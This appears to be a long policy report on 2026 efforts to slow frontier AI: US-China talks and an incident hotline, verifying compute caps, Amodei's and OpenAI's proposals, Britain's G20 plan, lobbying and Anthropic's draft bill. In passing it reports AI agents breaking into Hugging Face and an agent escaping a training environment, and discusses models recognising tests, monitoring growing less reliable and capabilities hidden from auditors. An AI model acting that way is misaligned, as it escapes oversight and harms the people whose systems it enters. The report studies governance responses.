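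By November 13, OpenAI was backing an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). This seems hard to reconcile with the company's position in October. OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may see controls as useful for only a few years.

OpenAI has been more consistent about wanting talks. On September 21, three days before Xi Jinping and Trump were to meet in Washington, it published a post asking the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a Gizmodo article, asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to lead such an effort. The next day, an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about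 the two countries working together and called communication a starting place (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*).

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest in looser controls, because it would sell the chips. Huang has argued with Amodei about China all year, and in an October article Stan described OpenAI's silence as serving Nvidia's interests. Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Google asked in 2025 for controls that burdened American cloud companies less, and it has joined OpenAI and Anthropic in condemning distillation. Hassabis's own proposals for a slower pace have focused on testing and standards.

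After Kimi K3 came out in July, supporters of open models accused Anthropic of turning the Trump administration against these models. Amodei replied that he opposed selling chips to China but had nothing against open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models*.

### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry responded to the September essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He called for "open and inclusive development" of AI. In a harsher editorial, the state-run Global Times said the essay looked like a statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s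 calls to slow AI* (2026).

The state newspaper also interviewed Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a slowdown needed China's cooperation while seeking to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open models. A state newspaper can choose experts who will say what it wants, but Lee, who works for an American institute, raised a question close to Xiang's complaint.

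The dispute over distillation worsened the essay's reception. Days before the essay appeared, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The Next Web presented the ministry's criticism as a reply to Amodei, but the Associated Press connected it to the agencies' accusation, a more natural subject for a commerce ministry.

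In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) read the foreign ministry's response as a rejection of slowing down. Singer thought the position might change if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the published remarks, Guo attacked the essay's tone but did not discuss how fast AI should develop, which leaves some room for such a change. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

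China has its own plans for global AI governance. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, which said AI should always remain under human control and proposed testing systems according to their risk. It also opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi has since called for a governance framework among developing countries and promoted China as a leader in open-source AI. These plans offer other countries access to AI but do not limit how fast it is developed. They also conflict with Amodei's terms, because he wants the chip controls to remain in place under an agreement, while Beijing wants them lifted.

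Chinese developers have said less about slowing down. In a personal blog post on September 13 that went viral, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match him within a year at his job, writing the low-level programs that make AI run fast on chips. He said he kept working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." American labs give the same reason for not stopping unilaterally.

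But Liu did not want Anthropic to win that race. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and he thought cheap, open models would better protect everyone else. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts look for commercial motives behind American warnings and miss how sincerely people like Amodei hold their beliefs. Liu was writing for himself, and DeepSeek did not endorse the post. Still, the post suggests that an American company pressing for chip controls is poorly placed to argue for a joint slowdown, even to Chinese engineers who dislike the race.

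### The state visit and the hotline

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match, except that the White House's refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

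Press reports compared the channel to the nuclear hotlines of the Cold War. It does not slow AI development, but it could be useful if, for example, runaway agents from an American lab attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the US government was responsible. Neither government's quoted statement defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. The White House accord that followed a few days later does not require reports either, so officials might have nothing to pass on.

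Company lobbying may have helped, but there is little evidence that it did. Trump and Xi had already agreed to a government dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to China in May, before the employees' letter and Amodei's essay (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). Xinhua's short report doesn't mention an incident channel, so the governments may have added it over the summer. By then the companies were calling for international coordination, and Altman was reportedly due to attend the state dinner (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

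OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that summer, which could have persuaded officials to want a hotline even without lobbying. Good evidence that companies influenced the agreement would be a company draft that resembled it, or an official who credited a company with the idea. Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay but took no credit for it. Trump continued to dismiss fears about AI, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). Britain later offered to mediate between them.

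### What inspectors would have to count

If the two governments agreed to a limit, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Most proposals for verifying this start with computing power, because chips and data centers are easier to find than research ideas.

| What to count | How to check | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Compare sales records and serial numbers with what inspectors find | Smuggle chips, or make them without declaring them |
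| Data centres | Look for large buildings and heavy power use, then visit | Spread chips over ordinary industrial sites, or rent them abroad |
| Training runs | Examine logs and monitor traffic between chips | Disguise training as work for customers |

A country can do some of this alone, for example by studying satellite images, but visits and monitoring devices need the other government's consent. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) similarly distinguishes between unilateral and bilateral methods.

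Inspectors could account for 95% of China's chips and still miss a forbidden training run. Suppose a treaty caps each run at 10²⁶ operations, and a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. If China has a million chips and hides 50,000 of them, the hidden chips can reach the cap in about 58 days. Inspectors might notice the electricity use, because the hidden site would need about 70 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. However, a government could split the chips among several factories.

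Better algorithms make the problem harder. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling about tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and the hidden chips could train it in six days. To keep limiting models to the same capability, the treaty would have to lower its cap tenfold over the same period, and inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

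Open-weight models also weaken a cap, because anyone who has downloaded one can train it further with far less computing power than it took to build, and no treaty can recall the copies. A cap on training still lets labs run thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research, the process Amodei most wants to slow. Limiting the total number of chips would restrict this research, but it would restrict ordinary customers too.

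Export controls make verification easier by keeping China's stock of advanced chips smaller, so inspectors have fewer to find. But they also make it harder, because they give companies a reason to hide chips long before any treaty exists. A company that declared smuggled chips to an inspector would be admitting a crime. Negotiators might have to offer an amnesty, which would reward the smuggling that Anthropic wants the US government to stop.

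Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Inspection would also have to work in both countries. Anthropic had invited METR in, but still redacted much of METR's evidence about the company's research speed to keep it from competitors. The Chinese government would have to ask for similar access for Chinese inspectors.

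## The proposals of November 2026 and Britain's G20 plan

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of the main American labs called for limits that might begin sooner than a treaty with China, which could take years to negotiate. Amodei asked for a law that would let the US government stop a training run. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British plan for an international pact. According to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026), they all spoke within hours of one another, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release.

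### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
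3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. An agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's June proposal covered only the release of models, whereas the power to block training would let the government intervene earlier. Parekh thinks this power comes close to a "license to train", since the government could use it even when no danger was imminent. Altman asked the Senate to require licences in 2023, but later turned against prior approval.

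Amodei wants a defined process for these decisions to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had reason to worry about such calls after the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market in June. Lifland supports the power to block training but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. For example, METR and Anthropic had already disagreed over whether the company's July models might have crossed an early warning threshold.

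Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. The AI Futures Project prefers the limit on computing power, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out its version. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would check, and a cap would move most of it away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. An auditor can measure computing power more easily than safety, but the cap would slow both careful and careless labs. As Parekh pointed out, it would also reduce demand for chips, so Nvidia would have more reason to fight it.

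Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, the opposite of the federal preemption that OpenAI and Google requested in 2025. He also thinks that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### What a waiting period would do

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from models that write code for filtering data, which is routine, to models that build their successors without human involvement or understanding. The waiting period is meant to keep companies away from the far end of that spectrum. He compares it to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

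If a lab's new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, a lab that has to wait 60 days to use it falls behind by an amount of work that would take 12 days with the old model and 10 with the new one. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the lab back 30 days. The wait therefore slows a lab more when AI is speeding up research more, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown. But the delay from each model is shorter than the wait, because the lab continues its research with the old model in the meantime.

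Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. On these estimates, the waiting period would add less than half a year, so most of the time he wanted would have to come from his other principles.

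Lifland's figures are also based on two assumptions that favor the proposal: that the wait begins in January 2027 and that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a lab might avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant alone. An agency would need a way to measure how much more capable one model is than another, and OpenAI had proposed one eight days earlier.

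### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under their plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Labs would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

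The two founders wrote that even if a system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a reason to keep a limit even after researchers have solved alignment, so OpenAI's proposal is stricter in principle than Amodei's. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and his thresholds would let a lab continue once its safety work had caught up.

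The first threshold in OpenAI's plan would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Researchers now do much of this monitoring by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of checking alignment to become less reliable and models to get better at recognising tests. He wants labs to stop at an agreed limit until researchers reach a particular milestone, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

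OpenAI would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to show how close a model is to the limit. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that average. If the correct tokens in a four-token phrase had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the log-perplexity would be about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.8, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

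In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers create new abilities mostly by getting models to predict better, and that their many other techniques mainly put those abilities to use. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would show competitors where the company stood. Anthropic had recently redacted that kind of information from METR's report.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If the logarithms are natural, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token only from 49.7% to 50.7%, so regulators would have to measure very precisely. OpenAI has now suggested a unit, which its 2023 cap lacked, but neither Pachocki nor the memo set a first limit.

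### Could anyone enforce a perplexity limit?

Labs divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum of −ln *p* is 1,000 for each. If one lab divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities are 0.77 and 0.63, and only the second lab would violate a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic much closer to any limit. Dividing the sum by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as both labs used the same test text.

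Cheating is harder to prevent. Companies usually want their models to score well, but under a perplexity limit they would want a worse score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. An auditor would easily spot this, but subtler versions might work. Auditors would have to read a company's training methods and data, and might have to train its model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which a company could have good technical reasons to do.

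A limit on perplexity would also miss improvements that developers make after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems without breaking the limit. Companies could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them, so progress could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. Spies could steal the unused methods and help another country catch up.

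Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would give people more time and they could improve the standard later. They would prefer a limit on computing power. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the memo, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI has committed to so far, because the company has proposed a way to measure a limit but has not given a number that a lab could exceed.

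### Who would decide, and for which countries

| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Congress, then a qualified agency | The labs, by agreement, though society should decide how far AI may exceed people |
| **What triggers a limit** | A capability threshold without matching safety, or a much stronger model (for the wait) | A capability threshold relative to people, perhaps measured by perplexity |
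| **Who enforces it** | The government, which could block training | Nobody named |
| **What is international** | Principles for non-US laws too, talks with China, and export controls | A commitment for every frontier lab, with no stated role for governments |

OpenAI's plan would be quicker to start because it does not need Congress. But a private agreement among the labs would carry the same antitrust risk as any joint pause, and it would not bind a lab that refused to join. Amodei cites the second problem as a reason to legislate: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature, and his adviser David Sacks has attacked Amodei's plan as regulatory capture.

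The two plans could work together. Amodei's agency needs a way to decide which models count as significantly more capable. Perplexity could help, although it would miss gains made after pretraining. According to Parekh, Amodei credited OpenAI for the new measure.

Neither plan would bind a Chinese lab. Amodei supports three export-control bills, listed by Mowshowitz as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, and argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI's memo says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. This gives governments a reason to resist the memo's proposed limits, and the memo offers them nothing in return for accepting them. Altman had taken a more international position in September, when he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

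Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. A pause would be more convincing than an essay, but it would use up some of the United States' short lead before China had agreed to anything.

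### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking alone. He called them experiments, so the company has not promised to continue them.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment.

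Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. A few days earlier, Axios had reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A release pause protects the public from misuse, but the company's own staff can still use the model, including to build its successor.

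The 14-day wait applies to that internal use, but only for research on making future models more capable, so safety and security teams can use a new model immediately. Parekh also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. These transfers might slow the company more than the wait does, though Anthropic has not published an estimate.

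Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had wanted Anthropic to stop entirely, called the wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remained before AI reached a critical level. Six waits would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each one. Lifland is more positive, and estimates that applying the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that superintelligence would be delayed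 by 37 days.

### Why six weeks may become two or three days

Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They simulated AI progress with one pretraining run starting six weeks late while other research continued, and they think the model slightly underestimates the effect.

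The delay shrinks so much largely because the lab keeps working during the six weeks. If better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability tenfold every two years, the rate Ho and colleagues cited, six weeks of research saves about 12%. A training run that would have taken 100 days then takes 88, recovering 12 of the 42 lost days. The lab can also keep improving its existing models. This calculation covers only part of the recovery and does not reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days. That estimate is less certain than it sounds because it depends on assumptions about how fast AI will automate its own development.

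The estimate also doesn't account for the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the delay may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic loses from a delay and Lifland what everyone gains. A six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead over a competitor, yet gain the world only a few days. This is a good argument for a law, since a lab that delays alone takes most of the loss and gets little of the benefit. Investors did not seem to think the loss was large, however. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

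### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that countries must urgently agree that people should always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work, and that AI could then improve itself in ways that people could neither fully understand nor be sure of controlling. He based this partly on conversations with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. He had asked the institute to publish a letter that afternoon, in which it briefed him on the growing risks.

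Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham promised to put AI at the top of its agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
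- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks resemble the first three of Amodei's principles. The guardrail on stepping in resembles OpenAI's first threshold, which depends on whether people can still monitor AI. But none of the four guardrails would make a lab wait, cap its computing power or let a government block a training run. Burnham's proposed pact doesn't limit the speed of AI development, even though the danger he described comes from that speed. He may have judged that more countries would sign a pact without such a limit.

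The British government has been unusually open about its contact with the companies. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on November 28, two days before the hearing, and asked what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Altman in the following days. Burnham said lab leaders helped persuade him that the danger was near. The published summary does not include Amodei's and Hassabis's answers, so it is unclear whether either man suggested the compact or any of its guardrails. The AI Security Institute could also have suggested them.

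Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, endorsed Burnham's call the same day. He wrote that he looked "forward to working with governments to get this balance right". He has supported a slower pace before, but the plan he endorsed in November would not require one. His support will help Burnham present the compact as something the industry can accept. It would be more informative if Hassabis said which binding rules Google would accept.

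### What Britain can do without Washington

Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, so he may well refuse the compact. The G20 normally works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. The other members can act without the United States, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when they adopted a declaration while it boycotted the summit. But that would leave out the government with the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic.

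China might be easier to persuade on the central principle, because Xi Jinping has called for human control of AI since 2023. The Chinese government could support the compact without accepting any limit on its own labs, and would probably welcome the chance to do so if the United States refused. Britain, which has also offered to mediate between the two countries, would then have China's signature but no way to check what Chinese labs were doing.

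Britain has more power over what companies sell and disclose. Amodei intends his principles for countries outside the United States too, so Parliament could adopt some of them first. It could require risk assessments, incident reports and outside evaluation from any company that sells a frontier model in Britain. The EU's experience suggests this can work, since OpenAI informed the European Commission about the Hugging Face incident. Parliament also has direct authority over Google DeepMind's research in London, though strict rules there might lead Google to move it to California.

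A waiting period would be much harder for Britain to impose, because it would have to govern what a company in San Francisco does with an unreleased model. Britain could bar a company from selling there unless it complied everywhere. But the British economy is only about 3% of the world's, and a lab that feared losing its lead might leave. It would be harder for a lab to leave a group of countries that included the EU, so the aviation-style import rules that Ho and colleagues suggested would suit such a group better than Britain alone.

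Britain can also offer expertise. Burnham said he would open the AI Security Institute's capabilities to other countries and help companies with independent evaluations. If several governments accepted the institute's tests, companies would have a commercial reason to take them even without an American law requiring it. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

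## Lobbyists, draft bills and campaign money

Companies that lobby the US government must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. Anthropic's reports for the first half of 2026 do not mention pacing or an international agreement, although the company publicly called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. That autumn, its lobbyists were showing members of Congress a bill that also left out pacing.

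### What the companies spent on lobbyists

Anthropic and OpenAI are still small lobbying operations by the standards of the industry.

| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million |

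The 2026 figures come from *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One also compiled most of the 2025 totals, which Raw Story and Particle.news relayed, the latter in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

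Meta spent almost twice as much in the second quarter as Anthropic and OpenAI together, but the two labs' spending is growing fast. Four years earlier, neither they nor Nvidia had any federal lobbyists. Both labs set records in the first quarter of 2026, at $1.6 million for Anthropic and $1 million for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and both broke them in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO's totals for the three companies are higher than Issue One's, so its figures are a better guide to the trend than to the amounts in the table.

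### What they lobbied about

A filing lists the issues a company lobbied on but gives only one spending total, so nobody can work out how much Anthropic spent on lobbying about AI safety. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists, who contacted both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. They lobbied on three bills about chip exports (the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts) and on others about military AI, children's safety and jobs. The *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March has a similar but shorter list. It also shows that one of the seven was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

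Some entries, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", are broad enough to cover a conversation about slowing down. Even so, Anthropic listed the chip controls it wanted by bill number, and there was no bill on pacing AI development.

OpenAI disclosed less. Its entry for the last quarter of 2025 in the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) reads "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". By the second quarter of 2026 it was also lobbying on privacy, according to Axios, while Meta's lobbyists concentrated on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy.

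These filings all cover periods before the employees' letter in July and Amodei's September essay. The labs then moved somewhat closer to pacing. Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that by the third quarter they were raising antitrust, a main obstacle to a joint slowdown.

### What the filings leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 does not count public speeches or articles as lobbying contacts. It also exempts testimony to a congressional committee and comments that an agency has formally requested. Amodei's essays, Altman's two Senate appearances and the companies' 2025 submissions on the AI Action Plan were therefore not lobbying contacts under the Act, though all were attempts to influence the government.

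Executives can also stay off the list of lobbyists. The law requires a company to name an employee only if that person spends at least a fifth of their working time for the company on lobbying over three months. Altman told reporters he had discussed pacing with White House officials, which he could do without coming near that threshold. The law also exempts what people say as members of official advisory committees. Issue One notes that Zuckerberg and Huang both sit on a White House advisory council on AI, and argues that the appointments gave them direct influence over federal policy.

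The July letter does not appear in companies' lobbying reports because the employees who signed it did so in a personal capacity. The disclosure law also does not cover conversations with foreign leaders, such as those Amodei and Hassabis had with the British prime minister in November. If a think tank or campaign group funded by a company lobbies on its own behalf, it normally reports that lobbying under its own name.

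Because of these gaps, the filings omit most of the campaign for international coordination, which the labs conducted through essays, letters and their chief executives. The absence of pacing from the filings is therefore weak evidence that the companies were insincere. The text that Anthropic's lobbyists gave to Congress is better evidence of what the company was prepared to accept.

### Anthropic's draft bill

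On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to a small number of congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model.

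The danger had to be a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Some coverage overstated the threshold by describing it as 50 deaths. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, also included injuries and financial damage.

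An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June. But Amodei's June proposal had also covered the dangers of automated research, which are the most relevant to pacing, and the draft did not include them among its grounds for blocking a model. The draft's periodic examinations were also weaker than the continuing, employee-like access Amodei called for in September.

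*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team and signs its lobbying reports, answered them on X over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement at length.

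| | The draft | Cimino's response |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Override some state AI safety laws, but leave child protection, whistleblowing and liability to the states | Make clearer that states can also set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model |
| **Blocking a model** | A court decides, at the Commerce Department's request | Keep the court, but discuss how much the department must prove |
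| **Threshold** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Probably time to re-evaluate" |

The preemption clause caused trouble because Anthropic had opposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Cimino said the company had held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. That position is consistent, but it justifies preemption only if the rest of the bill is strong, and critics thought it was weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim feared that passing Anthropic's version would use up Congress's interest in the subject and prevent stronger rules later.

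Hashim also argued that the bill might make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. In June the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening, without going to a judge. Cimino replied that the bill would leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. If so, the department could still do what it did in June. But under the bill, a company could challenge such an order by arguing that Congress had created a proper procedure and officials had bypassed it.

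Cimino compared the court's role to the way judges deal with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary risks, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace safety law a judge can halt a danger before hearing the other side, and he wanted the same for AI, with the model taken offline before the company argues its case. The government's only source of information inside the lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen, which would make a high burden of proof even harder to meet.

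Anthropic took the threshold from California law, including the state's frontier AI act, SB 53, where it mainly defines the risks that a company must plan for and report on. The draft instead made it a condition that the government had to satisfy before it could act, which made the same number more lenient toward companies.

The word "imminent" may have mattered more than the number of deaths. If a model had a 1% chance of leading to a million deaths over the next two years, the expected toll would be 10,000, far above 50, but a judge might well decide that nothing was imminent. A judge might well decide the same about a model whose main danger was that it would help build a more dangerous successor. The threshold would therefore have been least useful against recursive self-improvement, Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down.

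Cimino said pacing was left out because the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. This is believable for the details. It also means that when Amodei said publicly in September that the industry must slow down, his lobbyists had no text that would require this. By the end of November, he had outlined a stricter law under which an agency could block training and states could exceed the federal standard in most areas.

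### OpenAI and the states

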